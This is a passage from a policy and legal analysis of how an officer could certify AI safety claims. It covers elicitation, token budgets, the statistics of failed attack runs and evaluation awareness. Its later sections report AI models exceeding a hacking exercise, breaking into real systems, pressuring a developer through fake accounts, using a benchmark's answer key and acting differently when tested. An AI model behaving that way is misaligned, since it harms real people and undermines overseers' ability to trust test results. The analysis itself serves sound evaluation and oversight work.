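Everyone in the retracted paper's insurance experiment signed, and only the position of the signature varied. The retraction therefore removes a reason to put an AI officer's signature on the first page, but leaves open whether requiring a signature is better than not requiring one.

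Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly. In their online tax game, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States could keep more money by underreporting their income. Some players made no pledge, and the others each made one of 21 honesty pledges that researchers had selected. Ten of the pledges raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts did not predict which pledges would work best, so a legislator would have little chance of picking the right wording without testing it.

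This is good evidence that a pledge can reduce deliberate lying by someone who knows the truth and is acting alone. But an officer of an AI company may not know the truth, must learn it from colleagues, and may be under pressure to approve a release. Zickfeld and colleagues measured whether people honestly reported what they already knew, and did not test whether a pledge makes anyone investigate.

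### What an AI signer would be missing

Enforceable certificates depend on an agreed way to measure what they certify. Didion's permit gave a pressure range in inches, so anybody could compare the gauge with the log. Accountants have detailed standards for when a sale becomes revenue. But nobody has settled how to measure a model's contribution to a weapons project. An officer can certify a test score, but a regulator would find it much harder to judge whether the score justified a claim that the model "cannot" contribute to such a project.

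Inspectors and auditors also make a signature more valuable, because the signer expects somebody to check. The SEC must review every public company's filings at least once every three years. A separate board inspects the auditors. State environmental officials can enter a mill and ask for its logs. California has no comparable programme for AI developers, and Illinois will not require annual outside audits until 2028. The first auditors there will lack the decades of professional standards that financial auditors can use.

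Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to aircraft software as a model. The DO-178C standard requires manufacturers to document their software throughout its development, so that American and European regulators can trace how they built and tested it. An equivalent for AI would let an inspector start from a sentence in a system card and find the test runs that support it. This would be useful even before experts agreed on how good the tests had to be.

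As a warning, Kierans and colleagues also cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The research found that the industry had practised a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while observing its formal procedures. Japan's reactors had inspectors, standards and extensive paperwork, so adding those to an AI certificate would not guarantee that anybody used them to look for bad news.

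Even without an auditing profession, a legislature could adopt some features of the older certificates. It could require developers to state their test methods, correct errors promptly and certify that a filing is complete, as the Clean Air Act rules do. Those duties would work best for claims about a company's own conduct, such as which model it tested. An officer certifying claims about what a model can do would still need to know how much testing is enough.

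## What would be a reasonable inquiry before claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Before claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer should test the version it plans to release on tasks that resemble the threat, with roughly the tools, time and persistence of a real attacker. It should also have enough failed attempts to support the wording of the claim. Nobody has settled exactly how much testing is enough, but a judge could still reject some inquiries as clearly inadequate.

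Such claims usually take the form "model M is below threshold T". The threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to file the statement "model M cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help". Hacking is an easier example than biological weapons because testers can safely let a model try and count how often it succeeds.

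The table lists three proposed levels of inquiry for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A bare inquiry should expose the signer to a sanction, a reasonable one should satisfy the duty, and a thorough one would exceed it. No court has ruled on this question, so the levels are based on how judges have treated lawyers' inquiries and on recent research into model testing.

| What must hold | Bare | Reasonable | Thorough |
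|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version matches the released one | Results from an earlier version, with no comparison | Decisive tests on the release version, or on a near-final one plus a spot check of the final one | Every test repeated on the release version and after each major update |
| The tasks represent the threat | A public quiz on the subject | Tasks covering the hardest steps of a written attack scenario, with a pass mark fixed beforehand | Realistic trials of the whole attack, reviewed by outside experts |
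| Elicitation was serious | One attempt per task on default settings, counting refusals as failures | Refusals removed, suitable tools, several set-ups and attempts, and a computing budget at least as large as a likely attacker's | Extra training for the task, and an outside team trying to beat the developer's result |
| Grading is sound and the answers are new to the model | An automatic grader that nobody checked | Experts regrade a sample that includes failures, and staff search the training data for the test questions | New private tasks and independent graders for every decisive result |
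| The statistics bear the claim | "No successes", without the number of attempts | The number of attempts and of different tasks, with an upper limit that allows for repetition | A sample size chosen in advance, and the same test on a model known to have the capability |
| Somebody weighed the contrary evidence | Favourable results only | A list of all decisive runs and written answers to internal objections | Outside reviewers see the whole record and publish any disagreement |

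One bare row can undo good work in the others. Thousands of attempts prove very little if the model refused every request.

### The right version and the right tasks

Developers often begin testing before they finish training, so some results come from a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may not be the final one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mention that AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. Anyone who relied on the older checkpoint's results would have underestimated the newer one.

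As in the dispute over Google's Deep Think mode, an officer could easily find out which version the engineers had tested. If they had not tested the final version, repeating a few of the hardest tasks on it would usually show whether the difference matters.

Choosing the tasks is harder, partly because many thresholds are too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable". A developer with such a vague threshold can call almost any result "below T". A reasonable inquiry therefore requires the developer to set, before testing, the score at which it would concede that the model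 had reached the threshold.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives a hypothetical example of a good threshold. Science undergraduates score 60% on a developer's multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. Real laboratory work is much harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill. A score above 60% doesn't show much either way, so the developer must test further.

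This reasoning only works while models fail easy tests, and the leading models now pass many of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores to the results that Google had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow cyber tests. A developer whose model passes the easy tests may still be able to support its claim, but would need a harder and more expensive trial, such as one with human participants.

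### How far elicitation moves a score

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or it may have run out of computing budget, lacked a tool or refused to try. Testers measure the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with far larger budgets than usual, and let the models submit many answers to the same problem.

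Raising the token budget helped much more on some benchmarks than on others. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the sample was only 12 problems. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, rose by a similar amount. But a much larger budget added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a medical test, and nearly doubling an already large budget on a programming benchmark added 0.3 percentage points. A developer can therefore raise the budget in steps and stop when the score levels off, although a level score may also mean that the tools or instructions are limiting the model.

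Hacking is one of the areas where the token budget matters most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite only after using at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the leading models can complete 80% of the time a task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to about 14 hours, although this figure is an extrapolation because AISI's longest narrow cyber task takes 12 hours. If a developer had set threshold T at eight hours, the same model would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

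The same problem affects results from respected outside testers. The security company Irregular reported that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its multi-stage challenges. Irregular also worked with AISI on research into token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concludes from that research that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. An officer relying on a score of zero like Irregular's should ask how many tokens the model could use.

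Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, for example by making it write a plan first. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same general research tasks with three scaffolds. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures rather than excluded. The difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 6 points. One scaffold also came with different tools, so the comparison is imperfect. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds.

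*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation made a much larger difference than a newer model version on certain autonomous tasks. A developer that tests its new model with last year's set-up could therefore miss most of what the model can do.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. An attacker may find a way around the safeguards, and anyone who can download the model can retrain it to comply. Testers therefore often use a version with its safeguards removed. McCaslin and colleagues point out that removing safeguards can also damage a model. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on. When a claim is close to the threshold, a careful developer would test both versions and rely on the higher score.

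How much elicitation is reasonable should depend on who might carry out the attack. If the filing is about amateurs, testers can stop at the tools and money a determined amateur could get. If the developer writes "cannot" without naming an attacker, testers should assume at least a well-funded criminal group. AISI expects large token budgets to become cheaper as token prices fall, so a claim about amateurs could become outdated even if the model never changes.

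### Graders, test formats and leaked answers

When a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, the most dangerous mistakes are those that make the model look weaker than it is. Suppose an automatic grader misses one in five successes. If it reports no successes in 60 attempts, the model's real success rate could be as high as 6.1%, compared with 4.9% for a perfect grader. Testers tend to double-check surprising successes, but for this kind of claim they should also have experts reread a sample of the attempts the grader marked as failures.

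A test's format can also hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. Reed and colleagues note that when the test's designers later used their recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores might have certified that o3 was no better than o1.

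If test questions and their answers leaked into the training data, a model may score higher than it deserves, so a failure is even stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. Leaks still matter when a developer claims that a new model is no better than an old one, because the old score may have been inflated. They also matter if safety training has taught the model to avoid those particular questions without removing the underlying knowledge. Outsiders can seldom check for leaks, and Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

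### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose model M tries to break into a network 60 times and fails every time. The developer still can't conclude that M's chance of success is zero. If the true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* for which that chance is just 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, gives the same formula for any level of confidence. For 60 attempts, *p* is 0.049, so at 95% confidence M might succeed up to about 4.9% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation, in this case 5%. Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades when a treatment has caused no known complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits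 Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning in 1983 that seeing no harmful events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

A small success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that limit |
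|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

A developer needs 299 straight failures to exclude a success rate of 1%, and nearly 6,000 to be confident that a user with 100 tries would probably never succeed. Sixty straight failures support a much weaker claim than most readers would assume.

The last column matters most if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker knows when a break-in succeeds, but an amateur with 100 different laboratory plans may not know which one is right. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised the models' eventual success by about 25 percentage points when testers told them whether each answer was correct, and by about 9 without that feedback.

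These figures assume that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the next. They also assume that the test tasks are a fair sample of those an attacker would face. Developers often break the first assumption by repeating a few tasks. If M's 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six networks, and a model that fails once on a network always fails there, the developer has only six independent results. The upper limit then rises from 4.9% to 39%.

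Most cases fall somewhere in between. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how similar the results for one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten attempts per task and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, 60 attempts count as about 32, and the upper limit is roughly 9%. Kaur warns that using the corrected number in the ordinary formula gives only an approximation, but it's good enough to show an officer that 60 attempts may provide half as much evidence as they seem to.

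If an expert spends a week questioning a model and bases each question on the model's last answer, the whole week is one trial, however many questions the expert asked. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their results by counting each question as a separate trial.

But one good trial can provide more evidence than thousands of weak ones. If a method of attack works 90% of the time on models with a dangerous ability and only 10% of the time on models without it, its failure on M cuts the odds that M has the ability to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that matching this would take about 4,400 clean results from a fixed list of prompts, each with a one in a thousand chance of drawing out the harm from a dangerous model and half that chance from a safer one. A judge who only counted attempts would favor a developer that ran thousands of weak prompts over one that ran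 a single strong test, even when the strong test provided more evidence.

To use this argument, a developer must know how often its method works on a model that does have the ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable comparison models, but that almost none publish the results. The comparison also fails if the new model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

Counting failures is impractical for very rare events. Kaur shows that if a harmful response occurs less often than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response could not double the odds in favour of a model that is twice as safe. The developer then needs another kind of evidence or a weaker claim.

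### Results that point the other way

A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer ran the test several times and kept the best run. Suppose M succeeds on 5% of attempts. About 5% of 60-attempt runs would then show no successes, and a developer that did ten such runs would have a 38% chance of getting at least one clean run to put in its filing. The officer therefore needs a list of every decisive run, including abandoned ones, and a reason for each exclusion.

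One success in 60 attempts would raise the upper limit on the success rate only from 4.9% to about 7.7%, but it would also disprove a claim that the model "cannot" do the task. The developer should try to reproduce the success and work out what allowed it. If the model guessed a weak password that no real company would use, the developer might still be able to make the claim with a short explanation. If testers simply labelled the attempt an outlier, the officer shouldn't sign.

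Disagreement among staff is also evidence. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how long staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disputes about how to interpret them. An officer could ask the person who ran the tests and the colleague who most doubts the conclusion whether each would sign the exact sentence in the filing. Ignoring a specific objection would be much like Business Guides continuing to vouch for its remaining seeds after several had failed.

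Outside review helps only if the reviewers have enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that anyone verifying a developer's safety claims needs deep and secure access to non-public information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face fell well short of that. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven agreed questions, and they could not query the main model involved. An investigation this limited may still be useful, but an officer should learn what the limits were before relying on it.

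### What safety reports leave out

STREAM contains 28 requirements for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark. They cover, among other things, the version tested, active safeguards, elicitation methods, grading, the uncertainty of the result and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Twenty-three experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies commented on drafts. A developer may keep dangerous details private if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party vouches for them.

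Reed and colleagues compared STREAM with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed available. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion about the model's abilities. The reports predate STREAM, and the comparison is now more than a year old, but a judge would need to know how the developer tried to elicit the capability and what results would have changed its conclusion.

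Newer research suggests incomplete reporting remains common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-test combinations, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Most of the tests were ordinary benchmarks rather than tests for dangerous abilities. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models found only one measure of harmful responses that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

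That measure came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The model gave at least one response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or about 1.2%. But testers collected five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses out of 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would see a harmful answer.

Regulators cannot tell whether an inquiry was adequate just from how complete the report is. Developers leave out details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and sometimes because nobody asked for them. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could satisfy STREAM while describing a badly flawed test. Regulators could use STREAM as a list of questions, but they would still have to judge the answers.

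Vishwarupe and colleagues would make the disclosure required depend on the strength of the claim. Researchers would publish their evidence where they safely can, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If the panel cannot see the evidence either, they could mention the result as background but not use it to claim that a model is below a threshold. The proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but it would work well for safety filings. A regulator could accept secret evidence for a strong claim as long as an independent reviewer had examined it.

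### Judging testers who have no professional standard

Model testers have no equivalent of accountants' published standards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, refers to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards among the obstacles to effective audits. A developer could fairly complain that it could not have known what inquiry a judge would later call reasonable.

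Courts have dealt with this problem before by building a standard one case at a time, as the Federal Circuit did for patent owners starting with *Judin*. Judges also don't have to accept an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not yet generally carry them.

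This answer is only partly convincing. Case-by-case standards need a steady supply of published disputes, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their test records are mostly secret. The technology also changes faster than courts can decide appeals. AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task in its earlier estimates of cyber ability, and later found that the cap hid much of what newer models could do. If a court had approved that cap in 2025, developers might still be citing it.

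Courts would probably do better with principles that go out of date slowly, such as that refusals should not count as failures, or that ten tries at one task should not count as ten tasks. A regulator could publish the numbers and revise them every year. It could build on AISI's *Science of Evaluations*, which already lists a protocol for elicitation experiments, a statistical method for checking automatic graders and guidance on analysing the logs of a model's attempts.

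Until such guidance exists, it would be fairest to sanction developers only for bare inquiries. This also partly addresses Justice Kennedy's worry about judges' expertise, because a judge needs no scientific training to understand that a developer tested the wrong version or discarded an unfavourable run.

### A record for the signer

An officer who had to explain the basis for a safety claim, as Robotic's lawyers had to in *View Engineering*, could give most of the explanation in one page that points to the full logs. The example below, for model M, is entirely invented. In it, the developer has had to replace "cannot" with a claim that its tests can support.

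| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence to certify | "In 300 attempts on 60 simulated company networks, model M never broke in without human help. We estimate that it would succeed in fewer than 5% of such attempts." |
| Version | Near-final version, tested March 2–20. Staff repeated the ten hardest networks on the release version on March 24, with the same result. |
| Threat and threshold | A moderately skilled criminal group with $10,000 to spend per target. Threshold T is success in 5% of attempts, fixed on January 15. |
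| Elicitation | Refusals removed by retraining; standard hacking tools; the best of three scaffolds, chosen on separate practice networks; 50 million tokens per attempt. Progress levelled off at about 20 million. |
| Grading | Automatic check for a planted file. Two experts reread 40 failed attempts and found no missed successes. A search of the training data found none of the networks. |
| Statistics | No successes in five attempts at each of 60 networks. Upper limit at 95% confidence: 1.0% if all attempts are independent, 4.9% if repeated attempts at a network always end the same way. |
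| Comparison | A model known to have this ability broke into 41 of the 60 networks under the same procedure. |
| Contrary evidence | M reached the final step twice. One tester thought a better scaffold might succeed, and the team spent four more days trying without a break-in. The tester accepts the sentence as worded. |
| Not covered | Networks unlike these 60, attackers who guide the model, and attackers who can try many times. At 1% per attempt, 100 tries would succeed about 63% of the time. |
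| Reasons to reopen | Any confirmed break-in, a major update, a new tool or a large fall in token prices. |
| People and records | Names of the test lead, the main internal critic and the signing officer; date of signing; location of the complete logs, including abandoned runs. |

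## What would be a reasonable inquiry before claiming that a model behaves safely?

Before claiming that its model behaves safely, a developer should test it in many realistic situations, check how often the model recognised that it was being tested, search records of real use for bad behaviour, and let outsiders examine any evidence the developer can't publish. It should then claim only as much as that work supports. Probably no inquiry available today would be enough to support a sweeping claim such as "the model does not deceive people".

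### Looking for the worst behaviour

A claim that a model behaves safely depends on its worst performance, whereas testers measuring an ability look for the model's best performance and need only one clear success. If a model reports its work honestly 999 times out of 1,000, testers still have to find the situation in which it reports dishonestly. More computing power and better tools help less with this search than with drawing out an ability, because testers may not know what situation to look for. Even at that rate, a model that does ten million tasks a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

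In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code.

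The other 34 runs included nothing of that kind. If each run had the same 21% chance of going wrong, a tester who tried the exercise five times would have had about a 31% chance of seeing no problem. It would take 13 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and this was a common failure. (The 21% describes a model without safeguards, so it isn't the rate that customers would see.)

Conduct is also harder to define. Testers can tell whether a model broke into a network by checking for a planted file, but there is no agreed test for deception. If a model says it has finished a job that it hasn't, somebody must decide whether to count this as deception or as a mistake. A claim that a model's "safeguards hold" can also become outdated, because attackers learn from their failures and may get past safeguards that stopped last month's methods.

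Some researchers think that rare misbehaviour accounts for much of the danger. In the forum discussion *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that current models behave reasonably on the vast majority of inputs, but thought that bad behaviour on the tiny remainder could leave more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, expecting most of the risk to come from models that consistently pursue bad goals. Neither had data to settle the question, but if RohanS is right, a developer can learn little about the most important risk from a model's average behaviour.

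### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the public evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was working on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was being tested. It then identified the test, found the answer key and used it.

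Models don't always mention such suspicions. Anthropic's researchers built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that the model recognized it was being tested on about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model said it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly, but a developer that counts only what its model says will probably miss many of the cases where it recognizes a test.

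A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found some evidence that it can. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also reasoned more often about whether they were in a test. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed that reasoning and fell when they introduced it. At least some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

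The evidence from Mythos 5 is more mixed. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI reported that when it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so a belief that nothing was real can't fully explain its conduct. When AISI asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model's own account of how it would behave.

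A model can also mistake reality for a test. In four other incidents, an evaluation partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into real systems. A model that has learned to treat strange situations as exercises could be dangerous in a real emergency, even if it scores well on evaluations.

### Narrowing the claim

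Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential (ED) as the difference between how often a model does something in tests and how often it does the same thing in use:

ED = rate in tests − rate in use

In an invented example, a developer finds that its model schemes in 5% of tests and claims that the rate in use is no more than 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result seemed to support it comfortably.

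An average score cannot show whether a model behaves better in situations that resemble tests. Suppose one model behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every ordinary one, while another behaves well half the time in both. A benchmark with equal numbers of each situation would give both models 50%. Testers must score the two kinds of situation separately to tell the models apart.

One proposed audit produces a narrower claim instead of a new score. A claim that a model *can* do something usually survives, because the testers saw it happen. A claim about how often it happens becomes weaker if the model behaves differently in tests and in use. A claim that bad behaviour stays below some limit may have to be withdrawn, especially for deception, which a model could suppress when it recognises a test. If nobody can build a realistic comparison, the auditors treat the claim as unsettled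 and ask what evidence would settle it.

This suits a certificate of inquiry well, since the signer has to match each sentence to its evidence. The audit is largely untried, though. The paper applied it to published incidents without rerunning any tests, and nobody had yet measured the ED for any of them in ordinary use. The paper also raises a concern about who decides what counts as realistic. A developer could choose easy situations for the comparison, or train its model to do well in the ones it expects auditors to use.

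### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The new assessment appears in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) and mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model, Model 2.

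One of the eight claims behind Anthropic's rating was that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both widespread and unknown. Anthropic supported this claim with four arguments, each of which it thought made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, experience with earlier models and tests of the current one could both be falsely reassuring if models behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic listed as a limitation of the report that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

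*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

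So an informed outsider accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. Would the report have passed if an officer had certified it under a rule like Rule 11?

There is a good case that Anthropic's inquiry would meet a Rule 11-style standard. Rule 11 requires evidentiary support, not proof, and Anthropic had a great deal of evidence. It gave a rating of "low", disclosed important limitations and persuaded a sceptical reviewer that the rating was probably right. Q-Pharma avoided sanctions after a much less thorough inquiry. A judge who sanctioned Anthropic for failing to rule out misalignment would also be punishing it for not proving something that its rating did not strictly require.

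The opposite answer starts from *Judin*, in which the Federal Circuit held that later evidence could not make up for a poor inquiry before filing. An earlier METR review fits that ruling more closely. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error an officer could have found in minutes.

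METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Under Greenberg's approach in *Garr*, an officer who had nothing better than the survey could be sanctioned despite being right. The officer might avoid a sanction if Anthropic had stronger evidence at the time but left it out of the report. Under the more lenient test used in California's federal courts, a true conclusion would probably protect the officer either way.

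It is better to judge each sentence separately, as courts do with factual claims under Rule 11. "The risk is low because the models lack the necessary abilities" would probably have passed in August. "The risk is low because our monitoring would catch misbehaviour" might have failed, depending on what the withheld examples contained. An officer should therefore certify the reasons as well as the rating. The reasons also determine how long the rating stays valid, since one that depends on limited abilities could become wrong with the next model, while one that depends on good conduct might not.

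### What a developer can still check

A developer can make its tests more realistic by basing them on real work. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest mixing test tasks with ordinary ones and asking independent raters to tell them apart. If the raters can, the model probably can too. A test that the raters can't identify is better, but a model may still notice details that people miss. Testers can then change one detail at a time to see which ones affect behaviour, as AISI did when it told Mythos 5 that the target was real.

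Records of past use and testing contain evidence that new tests can't provide, but they are hard to search. On July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the missed transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

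Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The first search was probably a reasonable basis for saying "we have found three incidents", since Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly, but it would not have supported saying "there were three incidents". Once staff knew the search had missed something, they had to look further.

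The second search supports a stronger claim but doesn't make it certain. Finding all four known incidents is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that detects as few as 47% of incidents. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find. Anthropic could learn more by planting invented incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

A new model has no record of public use when its developer first files a claim about it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR based its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 partly on the weeks the model had spent in public use without a major incident. Regulators could accept a narrow claim at release and require an update after a month or two of wider use.

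Developers should be especially careful when explaining why something went wrong. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress to see the break-ins as a result of the misconfiguration, not as a sign that the models had bad goals. Anthropic later retreated from this position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the matter could have been handled better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, Anthropic blamed a security failure and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A misconfiguration can explain how the model reached the internet, but not what it did there. An officer could have certified the cause of the access within days and left the cause of the model's behavior open.

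### Reviewers who can see the withheld evidence

If a developer gives outside reviewers enough access, they can catch problems that the public can't see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other internal material, written answers and interviews with staff. A reviewer with both drafts can check whether the public version fairly represents the private one.

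That comparison mattered in a dispute about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level it had set as an early warning. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The same problem could arise with a claim about a model's conduct.

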